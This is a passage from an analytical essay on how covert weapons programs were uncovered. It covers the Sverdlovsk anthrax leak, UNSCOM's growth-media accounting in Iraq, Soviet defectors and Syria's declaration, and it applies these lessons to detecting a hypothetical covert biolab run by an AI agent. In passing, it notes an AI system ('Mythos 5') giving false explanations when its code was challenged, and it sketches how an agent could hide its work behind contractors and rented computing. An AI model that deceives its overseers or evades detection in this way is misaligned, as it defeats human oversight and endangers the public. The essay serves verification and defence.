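The analysts were asking whether the Soviet Union had built what the United States would have built. In 1986, 29 years after the photographs, the DIA still called the island only a "candidate" test installation.

Smithson counts this, along with Al Hakam, among the failures of limited thinking and groupthink. That seems a little harsh. The 1965 paper made no accusation based only on a fence, some towers and an old tip, and similar caution would have spared the infant formula plant. A looser standard would have identified the island but also produced more false alarms elsewhere. Better photographs alone might not have helped much either. At Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, the Soviet Union built a plant that could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten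 months. The bunkers were recognisable, but it was hard to tell from the outside what the other buildings contained.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

The strongest physical evidence of the Soviet program came from an accident. In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military base in the city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), because staff had failed to replace a ventilation filter. The wind carried the spores south across part of the city and the villages beyond. At least 68 people died. A ceramics factory just south of the base drew in outside air through its ventilation, and at least 18 of its 2,180 workers died.

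Anthrax also occurs naturally in livestock, and people can catch it from infected animals, so the authorities had a plausible explanation. Ten days after the accident, a district epidemiologist told local doctors that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. Health workers vaccinated about four-fifths of the 59,000 people eligible in the district, which was broadly consistent with that story. But other measures did not fit it. Firemen and factory workers hosed down buildings with chlorine solution, and soldiers bulldozed large parts of the military complex or covered them with fresh asphalt. Officials moved the patients to an emptied military hospital and kept families away from the funerals.

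#### The informants

The first public report in the West appeared in January 1980, in a small Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt. In March the DIA compiled the accounts of four Soviet informants. According to Smithson, the most important informant was a physician who had spoken with other doctors treating the victims. The symptoms did not match anthrax from food or from a cut in the skin. Seven or eight military reservists who had been inside the compound had died of inhalation anthrax within hours of reaching hospital.

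The informants were right about the source but probably wrong about how the leak happened. They described a loud bang, and in 1986 the DIA concluded that a pressurised system had probably exploded. The later account of a missing filter involves no explosion.

Some outside experts accepted the Soviet version, and governments and scientists were still arguing over second-hand accounts seven years after the leak. In 1986, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, interviewed senior Soviet health officials in Moscow and judged the meat explanation plausible and consistent with the medical literature.

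#### The map

Meselson also did the most to settle the matter. In June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city. The authorities supplied a list of 68 people who had died. The researchers visited relatives at home and asked where each victim had lived and where they had been during working hours in early April 1979. They compared the answers with hospital records and weather data.

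The two explanations predict different geographic patterns of cases. Bad meat should produce clusters around households and the shops that supplied them. A cloud of spores lasts only briefly, so its victims should have been in its path at the same time, wherever they lived.

Meselson and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 1994, as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They had identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. Most of the patients' daytime locations lay in a narrow band about four kilometres long that ran from the military base to the southern edge of the city, while their home addresses formed no clear pattern. Sheep and cows had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. The line ran parallel to the wind on Monday 2 April, which gave the researchers a probable date for the release as well as a source.

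This was very good evidence, and it did not depend on anyone at the base telling the truth. It did depend on the official list, which may have been incomplete, and on relatives' memories of a working day 13 years earlier. However, memory errors would have scattered the points on the map and are unlikely to have lined them up along the wind direction.

The study was much less informative about how much anthrax escaped. The DIA estimated 10 kilograms in 1986, and Smithson gives about 100 grams. Meselson's team thought it could have been anywhere from a few milligrams to nearly a gram. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, partly because nobody knows how many spores it takes to infect a person. Investigators can trace an accident to a particular building and day and still learn almost nothing about the size of the program.

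Even so, local pathologists had preserved tissue from the victims, and in 2016 a team led by the geneticist Paul Keim announced that it had pieced together the microbe's genome from two samples. It found no sign of genetic engineering or of resistance to antibiotics or vaccines. Meanwhile, Russian diplomats had gone back to blaming contaminated meat.

#### Accidents that nobody outside noticed

Sverdlovsk was exceptional because the leak reached a city. In 1971 an outdoor test on Vozrozhdeniye caused a smallpox outbreak in the town of Aralsk, but Western researchers did not publish an account of the connection until 2002. In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at the Vector institute in Siberia, pricked himself with a contaminated needle and died of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. His death left no trace that a satellite or a foreign doctor could have detected, and outsiders know about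 it because former colleagues described it.

### An experiment in the Nevada desert

Those cases all involve large state programs. In the late 1990s, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency tried to find out whether a small one would leave detectable signs. It built a miniature germ plant at the Nevada Test Site, the former nuclear proving ground, in a project called BACUS (Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures). The New York Times revealed the plant in September 2001.

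The agency bought the parts on the open market. The cost was about $1 million according to *Nevada Test Site*, a page on GlobalSecurity.org, and $1.6 million according to AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001). AlterNet's reporter found the equipment in a room of about 20 feet by 10 in a disused recreation hall. Staff ran the plant twice, in November 1999 and August 2000. They made only harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax in some respects, including one commonly used in pesticides. A Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed that the products were benign (Brugger, 2001, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*).

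The plant was partly a target for sensors. *Nevada Test Site* describes the kinds of instrument involved, including lasers that can identify substances in the air and cameras that record many wavelengths of light. Emissions can reveal a chemical weapons plant, as sarin residue in the soil did near Aum Shinrikyo's. BACUS was meant to find out whether they could also reveal a room full of bacteria.

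The Pentagon has not published the answer, and the agency's spokeswoman would not tell AlterNet what signatures the team had looked for or whether it had found any. A decade later the WMD Terrorism Research Center, headed by two former US senators, wrote that the plant had produced no observable signature and that intelligence agencies would find such a site "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to detect. The passage appears in emptywheel's *Project BACUS Facility at Dugway Has Both Fermentation and Weaponization Capabilities* (2011), a blog post that puts the plant at the wrong site. The center cited a book by journalists, so this is a second-hand account of a classified result. It is still plausible, given what analysts missed in Iraq, where the buildings were far larger.

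The plant was easier to hide because it was inside a closed military area, with no neighbours to complain or landlord to visit. But the people testing the sensors presumably knew which building to point them at, which would make detection easier for them than for someone searching a whole country. Official channels did not reveal the plant either. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) says that the Pentagon never reported it to the White House.

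However, GlobalSecurity.org's staff did find the building by comparing television footage of it with publicly available satellite pictures taken in 1998. The satellite pictures were good enough to locate an ordinary mustard-coloured hall once the staff knew what it looked like.

### Rented rooms and rented computers

The hypothetical laboratory with 20 contractors and 60 suppliers has about the same budget as BACUS, and it would probably show as little from above. Overhead imagery works equally well whether a person or an AI agent ordered the work, but it wasn't very good at finding small biological sites to begin with.

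An AI-directed project could be less conspicuous than a state's. Armies tend to build fences, guard towers and rows of bunkers, but a laboratory that contractors fit out for an unknown client is more likely to be in a commercial building among others like it. An analyst who flagged every such building with new rooftop ventilation would mostly find bakeries, clinics and breweries. Imagery would be more useful for checking a tip, such as a delivery address on a suspicious order. It might also help if the project moved on to outdoor tests, though its record at Vozrozhdeniye is not encouraging.

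Satellites and electricity meters can find a large AI data centre, but they can't pick out one customer's project inside it. The largest centres are among the easiest industrial sites to see from space. They cover many hectares, with long rows of cooling equipment and their own electrical substations, and they can use as much power as a city. An agent that hires contractors can rent its computing, however, and its share of a data centre's electricity is lost among that of the other customers. Someone who preferred to run a freely available model on their own hardware could manage with a single server that draws about as much power as a few electric ovens.

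Accidents may be more revealing in an AI-directed project than they were in the Soviet Union. Contractors who don't know what a laboratory is for can't take precautions against its hazards, and an agent that hires strangers by the task may judge their skill poorly. The consequences would also be harder to conceal. The Soviet state could empty a hospital, control the funerals and give every doctor the same story. An agent could send out false explanations, as Mythos 5 did when someone challenged its code, but it has no power over a coroner. An injured contractor would go to an ordinary hospital and could name the address where he had worked. He might not know what he had handled, which could delay the diagnosis.

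A leak like the one at Sverdlovsk gives a late warning, because it can happen only after somebody has made the dangerous material, and by then people may be dying. Minor accidents could give an earlier warning. A small fire or a burst pipe might bring firefighters or a safety inspector into the laboratory before it contains anything dangerous, although they might see only a half-finished room full of lawful equipment.

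## Inspections and accounting for materials

American analysts never identified Al Hakam from the air, but United Nations inspectors visited it in 1991, within months of the Gulf War, and found it suspicious. For almost four more years, Iraq denied having made biological weapons there or anywhere else. It dropped that denial in July 1995, largely because it could not explain a purchase it had made.

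Unlike a satellite, an inspector can ask the owner what a place is for and then check the answer. Owners can prepare their answers, as Iraq, the Soviet Union and Syria all did. The inspectors' progress depended a good deal on whether they had outside records to compare with those answers.

### Iraq's changing story

In 1991, Iraq first told UNSCOM that it had no relevant biological activity. Before the first biological inspection, it listed ten dual-use sites. When that inspection began on 2 August, Iraq admitted to a military research program that could serve defence or attack. Smithson (2011) calls this a "hide-in-the-open strategy" in *Statement of Amy E. Smithson, PhD*, an address to a conference of the BWC's members.

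By her account, the inspectors quickly recognized that a bakery, a blood bank, a dairy and a drug factory at Samarra were genuine. They had doubts about the laboratories at Salman Pak, the vaccine plant at Al Daura, and Al Hakam, which Iraq described as a factory for single-cell protein, a kind of animal feed made from microbes.

Before inspectors arrived, the Iraqis removed documents and some equipment from the sites, and at some sites they replaced the staff who had been there during the weapons work. They also forged documents. Over the years they let UNSCOM interview more than 200 people, but first told those people what story to give.

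UNSCOM explained its doubts about Al Hakam in a report circulated in April 1995 (United Nations, 1995). Iraq had designed the animal house with an expensive air-filtration system, though a feed plant handles nothing infectious. The Iraqis replied that the filters kept animal diseases from spreading. A supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered similar filters for a laboratory building. Iraq denied this, and when the inspectors asked for the ventilation drawings, officials said they had lost that page. Iraq also claimed that Al Hakam was to be one of the largest plants of its kind in the world, but could not produce any public announcement of the project. It had also given false information about where it would install a fermenter bought for the site.

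This was a good reason to keep looking at Al Hakam, but it wasn't proof. The infant formula plant at Abu Ghraib also had guards and filtered air, and it had nothing to do with weapons.

### The material balance

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had collected and tried to draw up a material balance. FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a history that the Federation of American Scientists put together from UN documents, describes the review. A material balance compares what someone acquired with what they have used, destroyed or still hold:

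missing = acquired − used − destroyed − still held

Material accounting suits dual-use goods because the quantities can be impossible to explain even if every item on the list is lawful. The investigator therefore does not have to find an item that only a weapons program would own.

The goods that mattered most in Iraq were growth media, the nutrient mixtures on which laboratories grow microbes. Hospitals use small amounts of them to identify infections. Iraq had bought its media through the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID). FAS's *Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID)* identifies this office as the main procurement agency for the biological weapons program. The inspectors had also learned from interviews that the office buying for Salman Pak and Al Hakam was in the Ministry of Trade but reported to the military.

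Iraq could remove records from its own files but not from those of its suppliers. In December 1994, UNSCOM wrote to a few governments to ask what they knew about sales of biological materials to Iraq. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency relaying a New York Times investigation, Israel sent copies of papers on the sale of 10 tonnes of growth media by Oxoid, a British company. Iraq bought about 39 tonnes in all. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful* names Oxoid and a Swiss firm, Fluka Chemie, as the sellers.

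JTA's report may overstate the case when it adds that without the Israeli papers the inspectors might have had to clear Iraq. The autumn review had already increased UNSCOM's suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons plant, and the inspectors went on to interview more than 50 Iraqis. But the papers still helped, because an invoice is harder to deny than a suspicion about a building.

#### A supply for 195 years

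Iraq acknowledged the purchase but said that TSMID had bought the media for the Ministry of Health, to be used in hospital laboratories, and that the size of the order was a one-off mistake. UNSCOM checked this against Iraq's own figures, which showed that all the country's hospitals together had used less than 200 kg of such media a year between 1987 and 1994. TSMID had imported nearly 39,000 kg in 1988 alone.

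39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years

The manufacturers guaranteed the media for four to five years. If the hospitals had relied only on this stock, they would have used at most 1,000 kg in five years, and the guarantee on the remaining 38,000 kg would have expired.

The packaging was also unsuited to hospitals. Growth media spoil quickly once a package is open, so hospitals normally receive them in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg. TSMID's came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. A single 100 kg drum held at least six months' supply for all of Iraq's hospitals combined.

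TSMID's order also covered only a few kinds of media, and not the ones hospitals use most often. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Health kept buying small packs through its own import office. Only months after TSMID bought two and a quarter tonnes of two kinds of media, the ministry bought a few kilograms of the same two. This is perhaps the most damaging detail in the report, because the ministry would have had no reason to buy more if it really owned those tonnes.

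UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes of the growth media still in storage. The other 17 tonnes, enough to supply Iraq's hospitals for 85 years, were missing. Iraq said that it had sent them to provincial hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed them all after the Gulf War, along with the paperwork. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq had not tried to resupply the provincial hospitals, although it had tonnes of the same media in good condition. Officials produced delivery documents but later admitted that they had "recreated" them. UNSCOM also had evidence of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which undermined Iraq's claim that the 1988 order was a one-off.

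UNSCOM couldn't determine from the balance what Iraq had done with the missing media. The April report concludes only that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the materials, and used some of them, to make biological weapons. The case was persuasive because any innocent explanation had to account for the quantity, the drums, the choice of media and the ministry's own purchases together.

### The admission came before the defection

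The dates, most of them from the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), show that Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, could not have exposed the biological program when he defected. Many people believe he did, and Smithson points out that an American president and a British prime minister have both credited him with it.

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | UNSCOM confronts Iraq with its conclusions, and Iraq denies everything |
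| March | Iraq submits a new declaration of a small defensive research effort with ten staff |
| 1 July | Iraq admits an offensive program and large-scale production of two agents, but denies putting them into weapons |
| 4 August | Iraq submits the same account in writing |
| 7 August | Kamal leaves Baghdad for Jordan |
| 17 August | Iraq withdraws the account of 4 August and admits filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads |

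(Iraq later lowered the number of bombs to 157.)

So the inspectors got Iraq to admit production without Kamal, but Iraq admitted that it had filled weapons only after he defected. The United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), which contains UNSCOM's last full accounting, states that Iraq "very substantially misled" the inspectors for UNSCOM's first four years, and that UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council.

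The material balance had made Iraq's denials useless, and Smithson thinks the evidence left Iraq no choice but to confess. The timing suggests that Iraq also hoped for relief from sanctions. In late May, the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had offered to address the biological question in late June if UNSCOM declared the chemical and missile questions closed and Iraq saw a prospect of sanctions relief. UNSCOM's report that June was positive enough on chemical weapons and missiles for Iraq to go ahead.

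The confession also showed a weakness of the method, because someone who knows which total the auditors are checking can make up figures that add up to it. By July Iraq knew exactly which 17 tonnes it had to explain. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had worked backwards and adjusted its new figures for production and consumption until they used up the missing media.

### Books that balanced too well

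UNSCOM spent more than three further years trying to complete the accounts. The 1999 report gives the figures in Iraq's final declaration for the four main types of growth media. Added together, they come to this:

| Iraq's declared figures, four main media | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Acquired | 32,160 |
| Used to make biological agents | 13,213 |
| Lost, stolen or wasted | 923 |
| Left in 1991 | 18,023 |
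| Unexplained | 1 |

Nobody keeps stock that accurately through a war and an evacuation. Iraq had calculated the figures for media used from its estimates of how much agent it had made, rather than measuring them. For one of the four types, UNSCOM thought Iraq had chosen the figure for losses to bring the total to zero. Iraq said most of this loss had occurred at a school where staff had moved equipment in January 1991 and intruders later stole or damaged some of the media. UNSCOM had reason to believe that the school had never held any.

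The real totals were much less exact. Iraq had left at least 600 kg of imports out of its declaration. In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 22 tonnes of growth media, but Iraq had already opened most of the containers of two types, and some had the wrong labels. For one type, UNSCOM could only estimate that it had destroyed between 200 and 470 kg. The import total was the only firm figure in the calculation, because foreign sellers had records of the sales.

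UNSCOM could still calculate a minimum for the amount unaccounted for. It subtracted what it had destroyed, and most of what Iraq said it had used or lost, from the imports it knew about. This left 2,160 kg, or about 11 years of hospital supply. A panel of international experts had reviewed the same accounts in July 1998 and concluded that it could not verify any part of them, from acquisition to destruction.

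UNSCOM also said it did not know what had happened to the missing media. Before the 2003 invasion, the White House listed the 2,160 kg under undeclared biological agents, one of several American claims about Iraq's weapons that turned out to be wrong. A gap in the accounts may come from a hidden stock, but it may also come from lost paperwork or bad labels. The 195-year sum was strong evidence because the discrepancy was enormous and Iraq's explanations kept failing. The amount still unaccounted for in 1999 was weaker evidence, because it was about a twentieth of the original purchase and the accounts had errors of several hundred kilograms.

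Iraq had misled the inspectors in the missile accounts too, by overstating what it had destroyed. It declared in 1992 that it had secretly destroyed 89 missiles, when the real number was 83. Overstating the number by six helped conceal that Iraq was building its own engines. Iraq had also listed its biological bombs and warheads as chemical ones, which made the chemical accounts appear to balance until it admitted in August 1995 that these munitions were biological.

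Laboratory tests were better at answering narrow questions. In 2003 inspectors dug up two bombs of the type that Iraq said it had filled with anthrax. The United Nations (2003) reported that the strain inside was genetically identical to the one Iraq had declared. This confirmed what Iraq had put in those two bombs, but not how many bombs it had filled.

### Visits to Soviet laboratories

The American and British experts who visited Soviet sites from 1991 had no such accounts, but they did have a defector's description of what went on there. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents internal Soviet documents that show how the leadership prepared for the visits. After the defection in October 1989, officials debated how much to reveal and decided to keep up the deception. The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest in May 1990.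 That August, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met his American counterpart with a prepared script that included the words "We have no biological weapons". The documents also suggest that officials were misleading each other, since a memo to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, gave a very selective history of the program.

Both sides then negotiated for months over which sites the visitors would see, how long they would stay, and how much access they would have. This gave the hosts time to clean up and rehearse. In January 1991 the visitors went to four institutes of Biopreparat, the program's civilian cover.

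The preparation only partly worked, and the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts kept them out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing airborne microbes. At the Vector institute in Siberia, a member of the technical staff said the institute was working on smallpox, and senior officials contradicted him. In Leningrad, the hosts said their milling machines were for grinding salt.

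The visitors could not prove their suspicion in a way that the hosts would have to accept. In 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open more sites, and another round of visits to non-military sites followed in 1993 and 1994. Russia never let the visitors into its military biological sites, and the arrangement lapsed. The hosts' rehearsals had done little to change what experienced visitors believed. But the visitors were guests of a nuclear power that their governments did not want to destabilise, whereas UNSCOM could return to the same Iraqi plant repeatedly, write to the suppliers and report each contradiction to a Security Council that controlled Iraq's oil sales.

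### Syria's incomplete declaration

Chemical weapons are easier to confirm than biological ones, and inspectors in Syria also had a treaty and a government declaration to work from. In 2013 Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and the OPCW oversaw the destruction of the declared stockpile.

A material balance of this kind can close and still miss a weapons program. If a state declares 1,300 tonnes and inspectors watch 1,300 tonnes being destroyed, the missing amount is zero, even if the state left other stocks off its list. In 2014 the OPCW set up a separate team to check whether Syria's declaration was complete. The team raised 26 issues and had resolved only seven by the time the Assad government fell in December 2024. Syria revised its declaration at least 17 times during the process. It had declared that it never used one of its production plants to make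 chemical weapons, but the OPCW reviewed the evidence and concluded that nerve agent production or weapons filling had taken place there.

The inspectors therefore knew for ten years that the declaration was wrong and could describe its errors in some detail, but they could not find the rest of the weapons while Assad's officials controlled the sites and the files. In 2025, with the new government's cooperation, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been involved in the program. In May 2026 it found the undeclared munitions.

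The original deception had survived inspections, laboratory tests and a dozen years of questions. It collapsed when the people keeping the secret lost power.

### Can biological inspections work?

The United States rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001. Other governments knew it disliked the text, but few expected it to reject the negotiating format as well, according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002). On the last day of a conference that December, American diplomats proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

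In her 2011 statement, Smithson replies directly to the view behind that decision, that nobody can verify compliance with a ban on biological weapons. She answers the objection that Iraq was a defeated country by saying that the biological teams worked quietly with ordinary tools. They read documents, walked through sites, interviewed staff and took samples, much as inspectors do under the chemical and nuclear treaties. They told the Iraqis in advance where they were going and made no surprise inspections until after the admissions of summer 1995. No government threatened force over the biological inspections before the first admission.

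This is useful evidence that biological inspectors can find things without forcing their way in, but it is less convincing as evidence that the political setting didn't matter. Iraq was under an oil embargo throughout, and its officials linked the biological question to sanctions when they offered to discuss it. A government under no embargo can keep repeating the hospital story indefinitely.

The inspectors also had to monitor many legitimate sites. By October 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites in Iraq, and it knew of only five that had played a significant part in the weapons program. The others included 35 research and university sites, and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. In countries with far larger biotechnology industries, a permanent inspectorate would face at least as large a share of legitimate sites. UNSCOM used cameras at a few sites and frequently visited a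 small number of priority ones, but it could concentrate on a single country.

Smithson asked the BWC's members to set up a working group that would study UNSCOM's experience and talk to its former inspectors. She did not ask them to adopt UNSCOM's methods wholesale. She said no government had systematically tried to interview the inspectors. In 2022, members created a working group on strengthening the treaty, and it was still meeting in December 2026.

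The American position has since shifted. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. Fifteen months later the treaty still has no means of verification.

AI software that compared trade records, company accounts and scientific publications across many countries might detect another 39-tonne order before it arrived. In Iraq, though, getting the information was harder than doing the arithmetic. UNSCOM needed foreign governments to hand over sellers' records, and it needed an Iraqi explanation to compare them with. Governments that don't trust one another's inspectors would also have to agree on who trains and runs the software and what data it may use.

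### Without a declarant

UNSCOM had a defeated state to question, a Security Council mandate and a list of sites to start from. Inspectors looking for an AI-directed project would have none of these. The greatest loss may be the lack of a declarant, someone obliged to explain what the materials are for. The 195-year figure was so damaging because Iraq itself had stated what the media were for and how much its hospitals used each year. Without those statements, inspectors would have known only that 39 tonnes was a remarkably large order.

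Governments can partly make up for this by requiring buyers of controlled goods to state a purpose and keep records. Each purchase then comes with something like a declaration, even if an AI agent filled in the form. The agent may lie, but a false purpose would have to fit the amount, the packaging and the buyer's other purchases, as Iraq's had to. An inspector could also ask the hypothetical laboratory to show where its materials went, as UNSCOM asked Iraq.

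The laboratory's small size is a harder problem to solve. UNSCOM's estimate of how much of one growth medium it had destroyed in 1996 was uncertain by 270 kg, more than all of Iraq's hospitals used in a year. Accounts that rough can reveal a national weapons program, but they will not reveal a room of equipment that uses a few kilograms. With only $1 million to spend, the laboratory would be much nearer to the smaller scale. A material balance would work better for goods with very few lawful buyers, where even one unexplained order stands out.

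Someone also has to add up the orders, because each of the hypothetical laboratory's 60 suppliers sees only its own sales. UNSCOM did this for Iraq after asking several governments for their part of the figures. No agency does it for private buyers of ordinary laboratory goods.

If the police or a regulator had grounds to visit the hypothetical laboratory, the visit might go better than those to Soviet institutes did. Soviet and Iraqi staff knew what they were hiding and had rehearsed, whereas the laboratory's contractors would believe whatever the agent had told them. An interviewer could not catch them in a lie, but they would have no reason to hide delivery notes or the client's messages. At Vector, a single honest answer undid much of the preparation. Everyone at the laboratory might answer honestly, and the inspector would have to notice that their answers did not describe a sensible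 business.

### Accounting for computing

An AI-directed project also uses computing, and here too inspectors could in principle compare what exists with its declared uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Scher (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the most detailed recent list of methods. It covers how governments could check compliance with an international halt to research towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Forbidden AI research differs from a covert project run by AI agents, but many of the same tools would apply to both.

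Scher lists 28 candidate mechanisms. Eight address covert projects, 12 address organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five check what known chips are doing, and three aim to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Several come directly from weapons control. Inspectors under the CWC may interview a plant's staff and see its records, and Scher proposes similar rights for inspectors of AI developers. He also suggests international search warrants modelled on the CWC's challenge inspections.

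For declared organisations, Scher proposes that developers keep records of their code changes, meetings and computing jobs, and give inspectors parts of them on request. Inspectors could check the records against a company's released products. A stricter version would use a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's software code, which would reveal any later alteration. Iraq's "recreated" delivery documents are a good reason to prefer the stricter version. He would also place full-time auditors inside some companies, as the United States has done with resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978.

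Much of the checking would be automatic. Software could screen a developer's code for forbidden research and pass on only the relevant parts, which would protect trade secrets. Other software could screen what users ask AI models to do and what the models produce. Many companies already do this to catch prohibited uses, and Scher thinks adding another category would be fairly easy. He expects it to be much harder to prove to an outside inspector that the screening covers everything. Users may also disguise their requests, and the AI doing the screening may be open to manipulation.

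Advanced chips seem well suited to a material balance because only a handful of companies make them. Inspectors could start from the number made, as UNSCOM started from the number of kilograms sold, and then look for undeclared ones. Scher leaves the problem of locating chips to other researchers, but he reports that about half of the research advances behind two well-known AI models needed less computing power than eight H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) provide. He regards a group of chips that small as effectively undetectable. The count would therefore have to be very exact. If inspectors located 99% of a million H100s, the remaining 10,000 would be enough for 1,250 groups of eight.

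Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, he argues, a covert project will need computing but no human experts, and fewer people will be able to expose it. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. An AI-directed project may have no potential whistleblowers, so of these two methods investigators would have only intelligence gathering.

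His proposals for inspecting developers' records seem more useful for finding covert projects directed by AI than his proposals for finding hidden chips. Most agents run on a commercial service, so the AI company is in a similar position to Oxoid in the Iraqi case. Each sold something lawful to a customer whose purpose it may not have known, and each has records that the customer cannot alter or delete. AISI already had such records of its agents because it had run the test itself. An outside inspector would need a legal right to request the records from a company, and a reason to ask about one customer among millions.

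If the project runs a freely available model on its own hardware, no AI company has a record of the agent's work. Investigators then have to go back to tracking physical materials, for example by counting drums.

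## Defectors, informants and people who refuse

Counting drums can show that a buyer has more material than he can explain, but only someone from inside the program can say what the material was for. Insiders supplied much of what outsiders learned about the Soviet biological program, though the first senior insider did not defect until 1989. The Soviet Union had worked hard to limit what each of the program's roughly 65,000 employees knew and whom they could tell.

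### How the Soviet Union kept its program quiet

The program recruited from the best universities, and most new scientists thought they were taking ordinary research jobs, such as studying how bacteria cause disease. Smithson describes four levels of access. Newcomers at the first level heard nothing about weapons. At the second, officials told scientists that their work would help defend the country against an aggressive American weapons program. Scientists did not learn that the Soviet program was itself offensive until the third level, when they also received an outline of some of the weapons. At the fourth, they learned details of particular weapons and some of the links between them. Scientists signed a promise of secrecy at every level. Few knew about all the work even in their own institute, and only the most senior staff could see the whole program.

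The cover story therefore changed with the listener's rank. Serguei Popov, who headed divisions at the Vector and Obolensk institutes, described an "open legend", which denied that there was any weapons program, and a "closed legend", which admitted only to defensive work. He gave this account in a 2000 interview, which the blogger jbmoore61 reposted as *Interview with Serguei Popov* (2008). The closed legend was cleverer, because defensive and offensive research look so alike that a scientist who doubted it had little evidence to check it against.

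Many guessed the purpose of their work anyway. Newcomers found it odd that they were forbidden to discuss their work with the laboratory next door, and they noticed the heavy security around nearby buildings. One scientist vomited within minutes of learning that he had joined a weapons program. Ignorance alone would not have kept these people quiet, and the state also relied on isolation, privilege and fear.

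Many of the scientists lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps. Obolensk was hidden in a forest, and nobody could enter or leave without permission, according to The Scientist's *Retraining in Moscow*. The KGB, the Soviet security service, guarded the sites and constantly spied on the staff. The program even had its own courts and lawyers. Its scientists earned good salaries and could use shops and holiday resorts closed to other citizens, but only a few of the most trusted could travel abroad. Many objected to the work but believed they could not resign without terrible consequences. They also had nobody to tell, because censors checked every newspaper and broadcast in advance and the parliament approved whatever the Communist Party decided.

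Biopreparat had legitimate civilian work to show visitors, but according to *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999), this work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of the organisation's 52 sites.

### What Pasechnik and Alibek revealed

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In 1989 the authorities let him travel abroad for the first time, to buy laboratory equipment in France, and he went to the British embassy in Paris. He reached Britain that October.

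Western intelligence agencies already suspected a great deal. American reports in the 1980s had linked at least seven military facilities to the program and identified the committee that oversaw it, but few people trusted the reports. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said they "went beyond the evidence too many times". Christopher Davis, who wrote *Nuclear Blindness*, helped to debrief Pasechnik while working in British defence intelligence. He says in *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview with the American television series Frontline, that his colleagues knew "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked detail, above all about the weapons.

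Pasechnik described a program about ten times as large as they had suspected. He also settled a debate among analysts over whether Soviet biological weapons would be tactical, for use on a battlefield, or strategic, able to decide a war by striking the enemy's population. Davis recalls that his heart sank at the first message about Pasechnik, because it pointed to a strategic program. Pasechnik's account also disproved British and American officials' assumption that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

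Pasechnik's information led to the protest to Moscow in 1990 and the visits of January 1991, and it helped the visitors interpret what they saw. At Obolensk they came to a large steel chamber. Their hosts said the light was broken, and one of the hosts seized Davis's torch. The inside of the chamber's heavy door was badly dented, which the hosts said had happened when workmen hammered it to make it fit. Davis took the dents as evidence of explosive tests with biological agents, but a visitor who knew nothing about such tests might have believed the hosts' explanation.

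Pasechnik's defection did not end the program. Smithson reports that Mikhail Gorbachev ordered development and production to resume after the visits. His successor in Moscow, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in January 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, and he promised to shut the program down.

Kanatjan Alibekov, who now calls himself Ken Alibek, moved to the United States later that year. Pasechnik had run one institute, but Alibek had been first deputy director of Biopreparat and could see nearly all of it. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, Alibek says he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the organisation's work. He told them about its genetic engineering, its plans to expand production in wartime and the military's plans for using the weapons. Davis writes that after this second defection, Britain and the United States felt certain enough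 to challenge the new Russian government openly, as late as 1993, about work they believed was continuing.

The CIA and the Defense Department concluded that Alibek had exaggerated how much biological agent the Soviet Union could make, or did make, each year. Visits to plants such as Stepnogorsk later revealed enormous capacity, which supports his claims about capacity but not about actual production. Even after both defections, the program's size surprised a co-author of a 2012 history of it. The co-author told Middlebury, the American college, that much of the book's information came from former weapons scientists. Russia has never opened its main military sites, so in many places outsiders still have only the scientists' word.

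### Kamal and the Iraqi documents

Hussein Kamal had more power over Iraq's program than either defector had over the Soviet one. He chose the biological agents and the weapons to carry them, and he ordered the rush to produce them in 1990. After the Gulf War he directed the effort to hide equipment and documents. About 500 people had worked on the program, and in late summer 1991 its chief scientist made the staff at two of the main sites sign a statement that they would face execution if they revealed how far the work had gone.

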